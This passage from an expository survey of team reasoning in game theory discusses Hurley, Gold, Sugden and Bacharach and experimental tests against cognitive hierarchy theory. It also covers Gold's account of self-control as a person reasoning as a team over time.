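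His later theory also weakens the argument from Hi-Lo, because the outcome where both players choose Lo passes its test of mutual benefit. Gold and Colman therefore don't use it when they explain why players choose Hi.

### Can reason choose the "we"?

Hurley held that a theory of rational choice should itself address which possible agent ought to act. She wrote that an individual can recognise that a collective unit "can bring about outcomes that I prefer" to any the individual could bring about alone.

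Her idea works well in a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Gold and Colman use a version in which a hunter does slightly worse if both go after hares, perhaps because they may chase the same one:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the Stag Hunt, a hunter does best if both hunt stag, so she has reason to want the pair to act as a unit that includes her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does best if her partner cooperates and she does not, so she has reason to want her partner to act as a member of the team, but not to be a member herself.

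Gold and Colman consider two interpretations of Hurley. On one, people should compare the possible units by their own individual goals. Hurley would then have to explain why these goals take priority over the group's. She might answer that it is individuals who make choices. But people make each choice at a particular moment, so by the same argument a person's goals at that moment would take priority over their goals over time, which most people don't believe.

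On the other interpretation, people should compare the units by goals that belong to no one in particular, such as the greatest possible happiness. Regan's cooperative utilitarian can do this when she decides whom to join. But she has already adopted a moral goal, and Gold and Colman observe that philosophers since Plato have looked for a satisfactory argument that a rational person must adopt one. This would give people a moral reason to think as a team that doesn't follow from whatever goals they happen to have.

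Other philosophers acknowledge the same gap. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that morality requires us to identify with Kant's Kingdom of Ends, a community that includes all our narrower groups, but she admits she has no argument that rationality requires it. David Gauthier argued in 2013 that rational players should follow a single set of directions for everyone that produces an efficient result and shares the gains fairly. He justified this by arguing that people could accept such directions as part of a society that benefits them all, but he conceded that he had not yet connected this social morality with rational choice.

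Nicholas Bardsley pointed out that the question "Should I ask what I should do, or what we should do?" is already in the first person singular. Gold and Colman conclude that purely instrumental reasoning probably can't choose the unit of agency, since it needs an agent with goals before it can begin.

Their conclusion applies to individual reasoning too. Nobody can use instrumental reasoning to show that she should think of herself as a separate agent, so it is unfair to demand such an argument only from the team reasoner. But this won't persuade someone who already thinks as an individual and wants to know what she would gain by changing.

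Gilbert can give that person a better answer. A party to a joint commitment is committed only if the other party is too. A self-interested player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would rather both players made and kept a commitment than neither made one, since she would get 2 instead of 1. Gold and Sugden think their simple schema is compatible with Gilbert's approach if identifying with a group is a public act of commitment. A member's reason for doing her part would then be that it is rational to keep her commitments. The difficulty returns when she has to keep this commitment, because she could still get 3 by breaking it.

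### Could individuals do without the team?

*Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) argues that Hurley fails to show that people have to become team members to coordinate in Hi-Lo or to cooperate in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. It argues that people will often do better by reasoning as individuals. Its more general objection is that the conditions that would make team reasoning rational for a team member also make it unnecessary to become one.

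Suppose a self-interested player of Hi-Lo knows that half the people she might meet reason as members of a team and choose Hi. She should choose Hi too, even if she doesn't identify with anyone, because Hi is the better choice whenever the chance of meeting one of them is above 1/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, if she knows that her partner will cooperate, she gets 3 by reasoning as an individual and only 2 by reasoning as a member of a team.

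In Hi-Lo, this shows that she doesn't need to be a team reasoner if enough other people are, but not that everyone could do without team reasoning. If everyone reasons as an individual, and each knows only that the others are rational, nobody has a reason to expect the others to choose Hi. The objection therefore needs some other basis for that expectation.

Gold and Colman consider several arguments for choosing Hi. A player might assume that her partner is equally likely to choose either option, which makes Hi the better choice. But if this were a good argument, her partner could work out that she would choose Hi and would certainly choose it too, which contradicts her assumption. She might instead expect other people to choose as she does, and treat her own choice of Hi as a sign that her partner will also choose it, but her choice doesn't cause his. Or she might use strong Stackelberg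 reasoning, and choose as though her partner could anticipate her choice and would make his best reply to it.

Gold and Colman accept that people may think in some of these ways, but deny that the first two are rational by the usual standards. In strong Stackelberg reasoning, the player needs no false belief about her partner, since she only acts *as though* he could anticipate her. Someone who only wants to do well in Hi-Lo may not care whether the reasoning is rational, because two players who reach Hi by bad reasoning still get 2 each.

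Individual reasoners could also talk to each other. In Hi-Lo, if one player says she will choose Hi, the other has good reason to believe her, since she would gain nothing by misleading him. Talking is less useful in the Stag Hunt. A hunter who plans to catch a hare would like the other to go after the stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7, so she would promise to hunt stag whatever she meant to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the other hunter learns nothing from such a promise. Team reasoning can help here, because hunters who know they both identify with the pair can each work out that they should hunt stag.

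The objection is stronger in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cares only about her own payoff has no reason to become a cooperator in a single game, unless doing so also changes what her partner does. Bacharach would answer that a team reasoner is trying to do well for the pair, not herself. This answer is consistent, but it gives someone who doesn't already reason as a member of a team no reason to start.

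### What entitles a team reasoner to count on the others?

Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, raises the related problem of what warrants a person's belief that others will reason as a team too. If team reasoning leads her to form a "participatory" intention, which is an intention to take part in a joint action, she has to believe or presume that enough of the others will reason in the same way. Similarly, it makes little sense to intend to play tennis with someone this afternoon while having no idea whether he will turn up.

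A player whose evidence leads her to believe that her partner will choose Hi can choose Hi as her best reply, without team reasoning. This leaves no problem for team reasoning to solve. Roth concludes that if team reasoning is fundamentally different from individual reasoning, it must be possible for the belief to be rational without being based on evidence.

Sugden could reply that team reasoning remains different even when it relies on evidence. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has good evidence that their partner endorses team reasoning and will cooperate. The player will defect if they reason as an individual, but cooperate if they reason as a member of the team. This is a good answer about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it weakens the argument from Hi-Lo, where the same evidence leads to Hi under either kind of reasoning.

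Bacharach suggests that a person who thinks of "us" also gets a sense of how likely others are to do so. This sense could rest on ordinary evidence rather than the kind of warrant that Roth requires. If a game made one player think of "us", she has some reason to expect it to affect similar people in the same way. She isn't treating her choice as a sign of what her partner will choose, because on Bacharach's view she didn't choose her frame. But if that is where her sense comes from, she could use the same evidence to choose a best reply, so Roth's question arises again.

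Gold and Sugden could instead deny that a team reasoner needs such a strong belief to have an intention. On their account, she intends to choose Hi, which she can do whatever her partner does. This may be sensible only if she expects him to choose Hi too, but it is possible even if she doesn't. This more modest intention avoids part of Roth's problem. However, people who act together usually intend more than their own part. Tennis players, for example, intend to play tennis, not only to turn up at the court.

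### Are kinder preferences enough?

An economist might say that all this is unnecessary because people who seem to reason as a team are individuals who care about each other. Hi-Lo provides a simple test. Suppose both players care equally about both payoffs, so each wants the sum to be as high as possible. The game becomes:

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

(Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are still equilibria, since a player who switched alone would get nothing. The threshold of 1/3 for choosing Hi hasn't changed either.

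Giving the payoffs different weights doesn't help. Gold and Colman let each player give a weight λ to her own payoff and 1 − λ to the other player's, so λ is 1 for a completely selfish player and 0 for a completely altruistic one. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so the weighted total is the same whatever λ is.

Disliking inequality or wanting to repay kindness doesn't solve the problem, and neither does any other concern that ranks both players getting 1 above both getting nothing. Amartya Sen proposed that people can choose which of several rankings of outcomes to act on, including moral ones. But this doesn't help either if every ranking a sensible person might choose puts both getting 2 first, both getting 1 second and both getting nothing last.

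Kinder preferences can make more difference in other games. In the Stag Hunt, a self-interested hunter should hunt stag only if the probability that the other will do so is above 7/8. If both hunters want the average payoff to be as high as possible, the threshold falls to 3/8. But both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would lower the average from 7 to 4.

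In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depends on the payoffs, as it did for Bacharach's benefactors. Gold and Colman use a version in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If each player gives the two payoffs equal weight, the average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each player should then cooperate whatever the other does, so the game doesn't become Hi-Lo, contrary to what Gold and Colman say. The economist's explanation is enough for this game without team reasoning.

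The economist can also get rid of the second equilibrium in Hi-Lo by supposing that players care about doing their part in the best combination. If a player gets 1 for choosing Hi and 0 for choosing Lo, whatever her partner does, she should choose Hi. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* reports that team reasoning theorists agree that changing the payoffs can't explain what team reasoning recommends, "at least, not in a credible way." This example shows why they need the qualification. It also fits the conclusion of *Beyond team-directed reasoning* that a certain type of individual intention leads to the same actions as team reasoning. But a player can't know that her part is Hi until she has compared the possible combinations and found the best one for the pair, so the economist has to use team reasoning to work out what the new payoffs should be.

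## Do people reason as teams in experiments?

According to Gold's handbook chapter, 54 of 56 people chose Hi when they played Hi-Lo in the experiments reported in *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010). This doesn't show that they reasoned as a team, because a player who has no idea what her partner will do, and so treats her partner as equally likely to choose either option, also chooses Hi. To tell the explanations apart, experimenters need games in which a team reasoner and an individual reasoner would choose differently.

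### What a test has to rule out

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not by itself show that people reason as a team, even though self-interested players defect and team reasoners usually cooperate. Gold points out that people who identify with a group also tend to like its other members more and to expect more cooperation from them. If two players cooperate more often after an experimenter gives them matching shirts, they may be reasoning as a team, but they may also have grown fonder of each other, or become more willing to cooperate because each expects the other to.

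The payoffs in an experiment are also only sums of money, which, as Binmore's objection suggests, may leave out something the players care about.

Coordination games in which both players always win the same amount avoid most of these problems. Both players prefer the same outcomes however they feel about each other, and it is usually clear what the pair should want. But if 96% of people already choose Hi, making them feel more like a team can't raise that figure much. Experimenters have therefore made coordination harder by giving a worse option an attractive label, by adding options, or by making the payoffs unequal.

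Bacharach and Guerra ran a small pilot study with misleading labels. They wanted to rule out the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's idea that people choose Hi only because its larger payoff stands out. If that idea is right, making Lo stand out in some other way should draw people to it. For example, an experimenter could name both options after flowers, call Lo "rose", and tell the players that most people had chosen "rose" before. If many players then chose Lo, the experimenter could see whether those who identified with each other more strongly went back to Hi. Gold thinks the pilot gave team reasoning modest support.

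Karpus and Gold explain that any experiment on team reasoning tests three assumptions at once: that people reason as teams, that they do so in the game at hand, and that the experimenter knows what the team wants. If the players don't choose as predicted, any of the three could be wrong.

### Thinking one step ahead

The main rival to team reasoning in these experiments is cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players reason as individuals but differ in how many steps ahead they think. In the usual version, level-0 players choose at random. A level-1 player makes her best reply assuming that everyone else is level-0, and a level-2 player makes hers assuming that everyone else is level-1. The levels could go on forever, but according to Gold nobody has found players above level 2.

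In Hi-Lo, level-1 players choose Hi because it is the better reply to a partner who chooses at random, and level-2 players expect this and choose Hi too. Cognitive hierarchy theory describes how people think and allows them to be wrong about each other, so it isn't undermined by the previous section's objection that a partner who reasoned the same way would not choose at random.

In other versions of the theory, level-0 players tend to choose the option with the largest payoff or the most noticeable label. Changing this tendency can change what players at all higher levels choose.

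### When the best outcome is not an equilibrium

Colman, Pulford and Rose looked for team reasoning in 2008 with five games that participants played once each. Every game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. Karpus and Gold give an example that looks the same to both players, so one player's payoffs are enough to describe it:

| Her choice | Partner chooses C | Partner chooses D | Partner chooses E |
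|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 6 |

A team should want both players to choose C, by any of the measures of a team objective described earlier. But a player who expects her partner to choose C can get 9 instead of 8 by choosing D. The only equilibrium is for both to choose E, which gives them 6 each.

In four of the five games, slightly more than half the participants chose the option that was best for the pair, and in the fifth 86% did. Cognitive hierarchy theory can't explain why so many people chose C in a game like this one. Against a partner who chooses at random, C gives a player 6 on average, D gives 7 and E gives about 6.7, so level-1 players choose D. Level-2 players expect D and choose E, which gives them 9 against D. C is never the best choice for a self-interested player, whatever she expects her partner to do, so the theory predicts that only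 a third of the level-0 players would choose it.

In a comment on this work, Sugden suggested that a population of 50% team reasoners, 40% level-1 players and 10% level-0 players would produce such results. In the game above, about 53% of this population would choose C, 43% D and 3% E. If he is right, most people who did not choose C were not following standard game theory either, since it recommends E. Gold reads Sugden as saying that cognitive hierarchy theory would also predict the participants' behaviour, but in this game it can predict only the behaviour of those who chose D or E and the few who chose C at random.

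However, the participants may have chosen C out of kindness to their partners. A player who wants the pair's total to be as high as possible, and who expects her partner to choose C, should choose C even without team reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence against self-interested reasoning than for team reasoning.

Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, tried to distinguish between several theories. They used eight games with three options for each player and four games with four. In all but one game, the Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory predicted different outcomes. The results were mixed. Participants often chose each of at least two options in every three-option game, and each of at least three in every four-option game.

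It is hard to tell how many of these choices came from team reasoning, partly because the experimenters assumed that a team wants the highest average payoff. Here is one of their games, with the average payoff in brackets:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 (3) | 1, 1 (1) | 0, 2 (1) |
| B | 1, 1 (1) | 1, 4 (2.5) | 3, 0 (1.5) |
| C | 0, 0 (0) | 2, 1 (1.5) | 2, 5 (3.5) |

The players' average payoff is highest, at 3.5, when both choose C, but the row player then gets only 2 while the column player gets 5. On Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual benefit, the team should prefer that both choose A, which is also the Nash equilibrium. A player who chooses A could therefore be reasoning either as a member of a team or as an individual.

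These games are also hard to work out. Karpus and Gold suggest that many participants may have chosen at random, or made the best reply to a random choice by the other player. They cite evidence from an early version of Bardsley and Ule's *Focal points revisited* (2017) that people choose at random more often when a task is difficult.

### Choosing the odd one out

In one of Bardsley and colleagues' games, two players each choose one of four options and win money only if they choose the same one. Matching on A, B or C pays each player 10, and matching on D pays each player 9. The participants didn't see these letters and could tell the options apart only by their payoffs.

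If both players try for 10, each has to pick one of three identical options. They match one time in three, for an average of 3⅓. If both choose D, they get 9 for certain. So a team should choose D, unless its members prefer a one-in-three chance of 10 to a guaranteed 9. But a level-1 player expects her partner to choose at random, so D is worth 2.25 to her on average and each of the other options is worth 2.5. She will avoid D, and so will a level-2 player, who expects a level-1 partner.

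This prediction depends on level-0 players choosing completely at random. Suppose instead that D stands out to them, so they choose it with probability *q* and each of the three other options with probability (1 − *q*)/3. A level-1 player then expects 9*q* from D and 10(1 − *q*)/3 from each of the others. D is better when *q* is above 10/37, or about 27%, which is only slightly more than the 25% expected from random choice. Cognitive hierarchy theory can therefore predict the same choice as team reasoning even if level-0 players favor D only slightly.

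The experimenters asked people either to pick an option, to guess what others had picked, or to coordinate. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people coordinate by starting from what others would pick without much thought, so they should favour options that are popular with people who pick or guess. Team reasoners can choose an option that is good for coordinating even if hardly anyone would pick it for its own sake.

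Bardsley and colleagues ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, but the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

The experimenters suspect that the difference came from other tasks in the same sessions, which used words instead of numbers. In Amsterdam, these tasks involved picking the odd one out, so participants may have done the same with the payoffs and chosen the 9. In Nottingham, the word tasks gave people more opportunity to pick a favourite, which may have led them to choose one of the 10s. If this is right, the Amsterdam result is weaker evidence for team reasoning than it seems, because people can choose the odd one out from habit without thinking about what is best for the pair.

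Bardsley and Ule later tested the two theories with a coordination game in which players could win or lose money. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning better than it fitted a best reply to a random partner. But participants differed from each other in ways the experimenters could not explain.

### When the best plan looks worse

In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) investigated when people use each kind of reasoning. Players in their games could match in three ways. Two were equivalent, and the third was always the best plan for a team. Karpus and Gold give detailed results from a similar experiment, which the same three economists reported in a 2013 working paper. Players saw a pie cut into three slices, each showing what "you" and "the other" would get if both chose it. If they chose different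 slices, neither got anything.

Each pair in the table below lists one player's payoff, then the other's. Level-1 players choose the slice that pays them the most.

| The two equivalent slices | The odd slice | Would level-1 players choose the odd slice? | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 and 10, 9 | 9, 9 | No | 74% |
| 9, 11 and 11, 9 | 10, 10 | No | 86% |
| 9, 12 and 12, 9 | 10, 11 | No | 73% |
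| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | No | 18% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 8 | No | 18% |
| 9, 10 and 10, 9 | 9, 8 | No | 4% |
| 9, 10 and 10, 9 | 11, 10 | Some | 80% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 10 | Some | 52% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 9 | Some | 30% |
| 9, 10 and 10, 9 | 11, 11 | Yes | 99% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 11 | Yes | 96% |

In the game in the top row, one slice gives a player 10 and her partner 9, and another gives her 9 and her partner 10. If both players choose the slice that favours themselves, they never match and get nothing. If each picks between these two slices at random, they match half the time and get 4.75 each on average. If both choose the odd slice, they get 9 each for certain.

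In the first three games, neither level-1 nor level-2 players would choose the odd slice, but between 73% and 86% of participants did. A dislike of inequality is not enough to explain this. In the first game, an individual who expects her partner to choose at random would prefer the odd slice only if she disliked being one unit ahead more than she liked gaining an extra unit.

But people did not always choose the odd slice when it was the team's best plan. When the equivalent slices pay each player 10 and the odd slice pays each player 9, trying for 10 is worth only 5 on average, compared with 9 for the odd slice. Yet only 18% of participants chose the odd slice. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to choose the best plan for the pair if its payoffs are more equal than those of the alternatives, and less likely if another way of matching is better for at least one player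 and worse for neither. The researchers suggest that no single theory can explain coordination.

The 2013 paper offered two ways to defend team reasoning. People may be less inclined to identify with each other when the best plan for the pair leads to an outcome that looks worse than the others. Or they may want what is best for the pair but be naive about how to get it. Naive team reasoners would see that 10 is more than 9 but overlook how likely they are to match.

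Karpus and Gold suggest that the team may instead want mutual benefit, as Karpus and Radzvilas measure it. Such a team would first keep only the outcomes that offer the most mutual benefit, and then look for one that stands out. If two slices pay each player 10 and the third pays each player 9, the team discards the third before noticing that it is unique. In the game in the top row, all three slices offer the same mutual benefit, so the team keeps them all and chooses the odd one. This could explain the choices in ten of the eleven games. It fails when the odd slice pays one player 11 and the other 9, because 30% of participants chose that slice and no such team would.

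But a team that reasons this way gives up a guaranteed payoff of 9 for an average payoff of 5. The proposal may describe people well, but it makes team reasoning a less attractive way to coordinate.

A defender of cognitive hierarchy theory could also adjust the theory after the fact to explain the 74%. If equal payoffs attract level-0 players, they might choose the odd slice in the first game more than a third of the time. If they choose it more than 5/14 of the time, or about 36%, it becomes the best choice for level-1 players. But the defender would then need to explain why the odd slice attracts fewer level-0 players when all three slices split the money equally.

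### What prompts people to think as a team?

These experiments make it plausible that some people reason as teams in some games, though Karpus and Gold call the evidence "at best, mixed". It is less clear from the experiments when people will do so.

Zizzo and Tan proposed that people cooperate more when their interests are more closely aligned. They measured alignment by how closely the players' payoffs rise and fall together, and found that this measure could predict cooperation in some games where each player has two options. But it does not predict the choices in the pie games. When the equivalent slices pay each player 10, the players' interests are perfectly aligned whether the odd slice pays each of them 9 or 11. Yet 18% chose the odd slice when it paid 9, and 96% chose it when it paid 11. And 73% chose it in the game where the other slices paid 12 and 9, although the players' interests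 conflicted there.

Bacharach's cues don't distinguish these two perfectly aligned games either. Both have strong interdependence, and a player couldn't gain by double-crossing her partner in either. Bacharach could still be right about the cues if the people who tried for 10 were thinking as a team, but naively. We can't tell from choices alone whether someone failed to think of "us" or thought of "us" and chose a poor plan.

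None of the experiments that Karpus and Gold review tested whether people choose to reason as a team, as Sugden thinks, or simply find themselves doing so, as Bacharach thought. They also didn't test how much assurance people need about each other. The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone cooperator gets −4 could separate the two theories, since only Bacharach's theory recommends cooperating there at even odds. An experimenter could ask players what they expect of each other and compare their answers with their choices.

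Karpus and Gold also suggest asking participants to explain their choices. This may not reveal much, since Bacharach did not expect people to be able to identify the principles they reason by, even when those principles are sound. They also propose giving people a task that encourages them to think as a group or as individuals, then having them play a simple coordination game where the best outcome for the team is obvious. But the task might also change how much the players trust each other or which option stands out to them, as the word tasks may have done in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

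## Can one person be a team spread over time?

Someone who decides on Monday to study all week depends on choices she will make later in the week, when she may feel differently. Some economists and philosophers therefore treat her as a series of agents who each act once, and ask whether these agents can cooperate the way different people do.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose a person can have a reward of 6 at time 2 or a reward of 10 at time 3, and values each at its size divided by (1 + the delay). Her values change as the rewards come closer:

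| Judged at | Reward of 6 | Reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| time 0 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| time 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| time 2 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

She prefers the larger reward until halfway between time 1 and time 2, then switches to the smaller one. The rewards haven't changed, and she could have predicted the switch at time 0. Economists call this way of valuing rewards hyperbolic discounting. Someone who took the same fraction off a reward's value for every unit of delay would not switch. If that fraction were a fifth, the larger reward would be worth a third more than the smaller one at every moment up to time 2.

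Decision theorists often model a person as a series of time-slices, each of which is the person at one moment, treated as a separate decision maker. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, stresses that this is only a way of modelling people, which suits the fact that choices and experiences happen at particular times. Theorists can use it without believing that people really consist of temporal parts.

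Gold's main example is a woman who wants just one biscuit with her coffee. Before she starts, she ranks one biscuit first, none second and two last. After the first biscuit, she ranks two first, one second and none last. When she has finished her coffee, her original ranking returns, and if she has eaten two she regrets it. If her earliest time-slice foresees this, she will see that she can only end up eating none or two, and she will eat none, even though all her time-slices prefer one biscuit to none.

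### What earlier selves can do about it

In standard decision theory, the woman's earlier selves can constrain her later ones. Before tea, she could bet a colleague that she will stop at one biscuit, or give the rest of the packet away. Such precommitments can work but may be costly or inconvenient. In this theory she cannot stop at one just by resolving to, and someone who relies on such a resolution is called "naive".

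Foresight helps, but not completely. Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* takes an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. A person who goes to the cinema every Saturday has to miss one of the next four films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order, so she should miss the first. But each time-slice counts her own evening double. On the first Saturday, she values that night's film at 6 and the next week's at only 5, so she goes out and plans to miss the next one. If she naively trusts her new plan each week, she does the same on the second Saturday (10 against 8) and the third (16 against 13), and misses the best film.

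If she can predict her later choices, she knows by the second Saturday that she won't write the report on the third. Staying in now would be a loss of 10 and missing the last film would be a loss of 13, so she writes it. She can predict this on the first Saturday too, but she still prefers to put the report off for a week.

Gold thinks this model leaves something out even when a person's time-slices all want the same thing. In the model, a woman crossing a two-lane street walks to the middle because she predicts that her later self, standing there, will want to go on. She reaches the other side, but each agent in the model crosses only half the street, and none of them intends to cross the whole street and then does it.

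### What should I do, over time?

Gold proposes treating the person as a team and her time-slices as its members. After the first biscuit, the woman can ask "What should I do now?", and the answer is to have another. But she can also identify with the person over time, ask what that person should do, and then ask how she can play her part now. The best plan for the person is to stop at one biscuit, so she stops. Her reasoning has the same form as a team member's in Hi-Lo.

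In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, Gold compares this with Aristotle's view that people who act against their better judgement have the relevant knowledge but aren't using it. Similarly, everyone knows that they will still exist tomorrow, but they may not think of their choice in those terms when offered a biscuit.

On this account, resisting the second biscuit is rational at the moment of choice. The woman doesn't need a rule to stick to past decisions, because stopping serves the goal she has now, as the person over time. Only her judgement as a time-slice has shifted, since what is best for the person is still the same. But if she doesn't identify with the person over time, eating the biscuit is just as rational, because it serves the goal of the time-slice.

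### Jo's examination

Gold works the proposal out in a game that she and Sugden devised. Jo has an exam on day 3, and can study or rest on days 1 and 2. Call her on the three days Jo 1, Jo 2 and Jo 3. A day's study costs 3 to whichever of them does it, and Jo 3 gains 5 for each day of study. Suppose that each cares about all three of them but counts her own experience double. If both study, for example, Jo 1 gets 2 × (−3) − 3 + 10 = 1. The payoffs to Jo 1 and Jo 2 are:

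| | Jo 2 studies | Jo 2 rests |
|---|---|---|
| Jo 1 studies | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Jo 1 rests | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Jo 2 moves after learning what Jo 1 did. Jo 2 will rest whatever Jo 1 did. Jo 1 can predict this, so she will rest too.

Both versions of team reasoning can recommend studying. In Sugden's version, Jo 1 studies if she is assured that Jo 2 will do her part. This fits the common thought that there is no point in starting a diet one won't keep. But Gold doubts that reciprocity and mutual advantage make sense within one person. Building the team's objective from these payoffs would also count Jo 2's experience twice, once in her own payoff and again in Jo 1's, because Jo 1 cares about her.

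In Bacharach's version, the objective can be the total of everyone's experience, which is 4 if Jo studies on both days, 2 if she studies on one and 0 if she never does. Jo 1 should then study even if she is sure Jo 2 will rest. Gold finds this unrealistic. This objective also makes team reasoning unnecessary, because a time-slice who merely wanted a high total would do the same.

Gold therefore makes the exam pass-fail, so that Jo 3 gains 10 if Jo has studied on both days and nothing otherwise. The total is now 4 if both study, −3 if only one does and 0 if neither does, which resembles Hi-Lo. If Jo 1 thinks there is a probability *p* that Jo 2 will identify with the person over time, studying is worth 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) and resting is worth 0, so Jo 1 should study if *p* is above 3/7. Gold suggests that many problems of self-control have such a threshold. For example, one cigarette makes no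 noticeable difference to a smoker's health, but smokers who quit are hoping for a noticeable one.

The pass-fail exam explains why Jo 1 might not start studying, but it doesn't show that she needs team reasoning. Players in Hi-Lo have to guess each other's choices, whereas Jo 2 knows what Jo 1 did. If Jo 1 has studied, a Jo 2 who only wants the highest total will study too, since 4 is more than −3. If Jo 1 isn't sure that Jo 2 will care about the total, her threshold is again 3/7. Gold could reply that theorists dispute whether rational agents can always coordinate by predicting later moves, but the prediction seems safe with only two moves.

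The new exam may also remove the temptation. Gold assumes that a Jo 2 who doesn't identify with the person will rest, which is true if she cares only about her own experience. But if she gives it double weight, as before, then once Jo 1 has studied, she counts her own loss from studying as 6 and Jo 3's gain as 10, so she will study without identifying with anyone. She would be tempted to rest only if she gave her own experience more than three and a third times the weight of Jo 3's.

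Gold's 2021 paper leaves open which game best represents temptation. Her argument requires only that a time-slice can have an incentive to do one thing when another would be better for the person as a whole.

### What a resolution adds

It would be exhausting for every time-slice to work out the best plan for a whole life. Bacharach had already described teams in which only one member, the director, works out the plan and tells the others their parts. Football coaches and heads of department do this, though colleagues may take turns as head of department. In Gold's account, an earlier time-slice can be the director, and later ones remember its instructions. An intention is a plan that one time-slice makes for whichever later ones identify with the person.

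This explains how the woman can sensibly intend to stop at one biscuit while knowing that, as a time-slice, she will have good reason to eat another. Her intention is a contingency plan. As in circumspect team reasoning, she may decide the plan is not worth making if she is very unlikely to follow it.

A resolution can also make her more likely to follow the plan. Recalling it may remind her that she has a past and a future, and so prompt her to think as the person over time. But Gold doesn't regard the resolution as the source of self-control, since it works only because a time-slice can identify with the person over time.

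Some psychological findings fit this account. Daniel Bartels, Lance Rips and Oleg Urminsky found that people who felt more connected to their future selves were more willing to wait for larger rewards, and that changing this feeling could change their patience. Gold acknowledges, however, that people who feel connected to their future selves may simply care more about them. She also points to borderline personality disorder, which often involves both an unstable sense of self and severe impulsivity. Her account would explain why these go together, but both are diagnostic criteria for the disorder, so some of the overlap may come from the definition.

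### Why identify with the whole person?

As with groups, instrumental reasoning can't determine which agent a person should identify with. Appealing to good consequences doesn't settle it either, because if the woman should give her later selves' interests the same weight as her present ones, it is hard to see why she shouldn't give other people's interests that weight too.

Gold looks outside instrumental rationality for a reason to identify with more than the present moment. Christine Korsgaard argued that people have to regard themselves as continuing agents to carry out their projects. Somebody who wants to become a doctor, for example, can't think of herself as existing only this afternoon. This reason is plausible, but Gold notes that some projects might lead people to identify with a group instead. She also considers Bratman's suggestion that people value governing their own lives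 over time.

Until one of these arguments succeeds, Gold can say that someone who resists is rational, but not that someone who gives in is irrational. Many people think giving in is a mistake, and her theory explains this only if those who give in had reason to identify with the person over time.

### Bargains, resolutions and plans

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower without a second level of agency. In his theory, a person's successive interests bargain with each other. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a drinker who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them in the afternoon. To keep to his plans, he has to get through the hours when he prefers the drink.

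A person may be able to wait for a larger reward if they treat today's choice as a sign of what they will do later. Suppose that at times 2, 4, 6 and 8 they can take 6 immediately or get 10 one period later, and they expect to choose the same way each time. They discount each reward by dividing it by one plus the delay. Judged at time 2, always taking the smaller reward is worth 6 + 2 + 1.2 + 0.86, or about 10.1. Always waiting is worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 + 1.25, or about 10.4, so they will wait, even though they discount the future as before.

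But taking the smaller reward once and waiting on the other three occasions would be worth about 11.4. She has a reason to wait now only if she thinks that giving in would make her later selves more likely to give in. *On Defecting On Yourself*, a forum post about Ainslie's theory, shows why she might think so. If a man starts drinking again early in January, wasting the fresh start of a new year, he can hardly expect to stop on an ordinary Tuesday. Giving in once is often good evidence that a person will give in again, but people can also tell themselves that today is special. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) makes this objection to a similar proposal by Gauthier, arguing that the tempted person will think the best policy is to resist every time except this one.

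Gold's account doesn't need a general rule. The best plan for the person may include an occasional lapse. Gold thinks this is hard to reconcile with Ainslie's view that a person's long-range interest must choose the same way each time.

Richard Holton thinks that willpower consists in not reconsidering one's resolutions. Someone who has resolved to have one biscuit can refuse a second without weighing it up, and this is rational if it shows a tendency that is reasonable for her to have. People do seem to refuse things this way. But Holton accepts that if she reconsiders, she may rationally change her mind. If the old resolution counted as a reason to refuse, she could give herself reasons to do anything just by deciding to do it.

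Gold adds that the woman can easily infer from her resolution that she has probably come to want the second biscuit, since she made the resolution for exactly that situation. It is therefore odd to say that she should not revise it. In Gold's account, she can admit that she wants the biscuit and still refuse it, if she reconsiders as the person over time.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, also aims to help people who reconsider their plans. He supposes that someone resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party, but in the evening thinks that she should drink more. She acts against her present judgement if she sticks to her resolution, and breaks with her earlier plan if she drops it. Either way, it is not clear that she is governing her own life over time.

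Bratman's solution is that she may also care about governing her own life over time. Together with the morning's resolution, this concern can lead her to come to favour stopping at one glass that evening. But it may not outweigh her other concerns, and rationality does not require her to have it.

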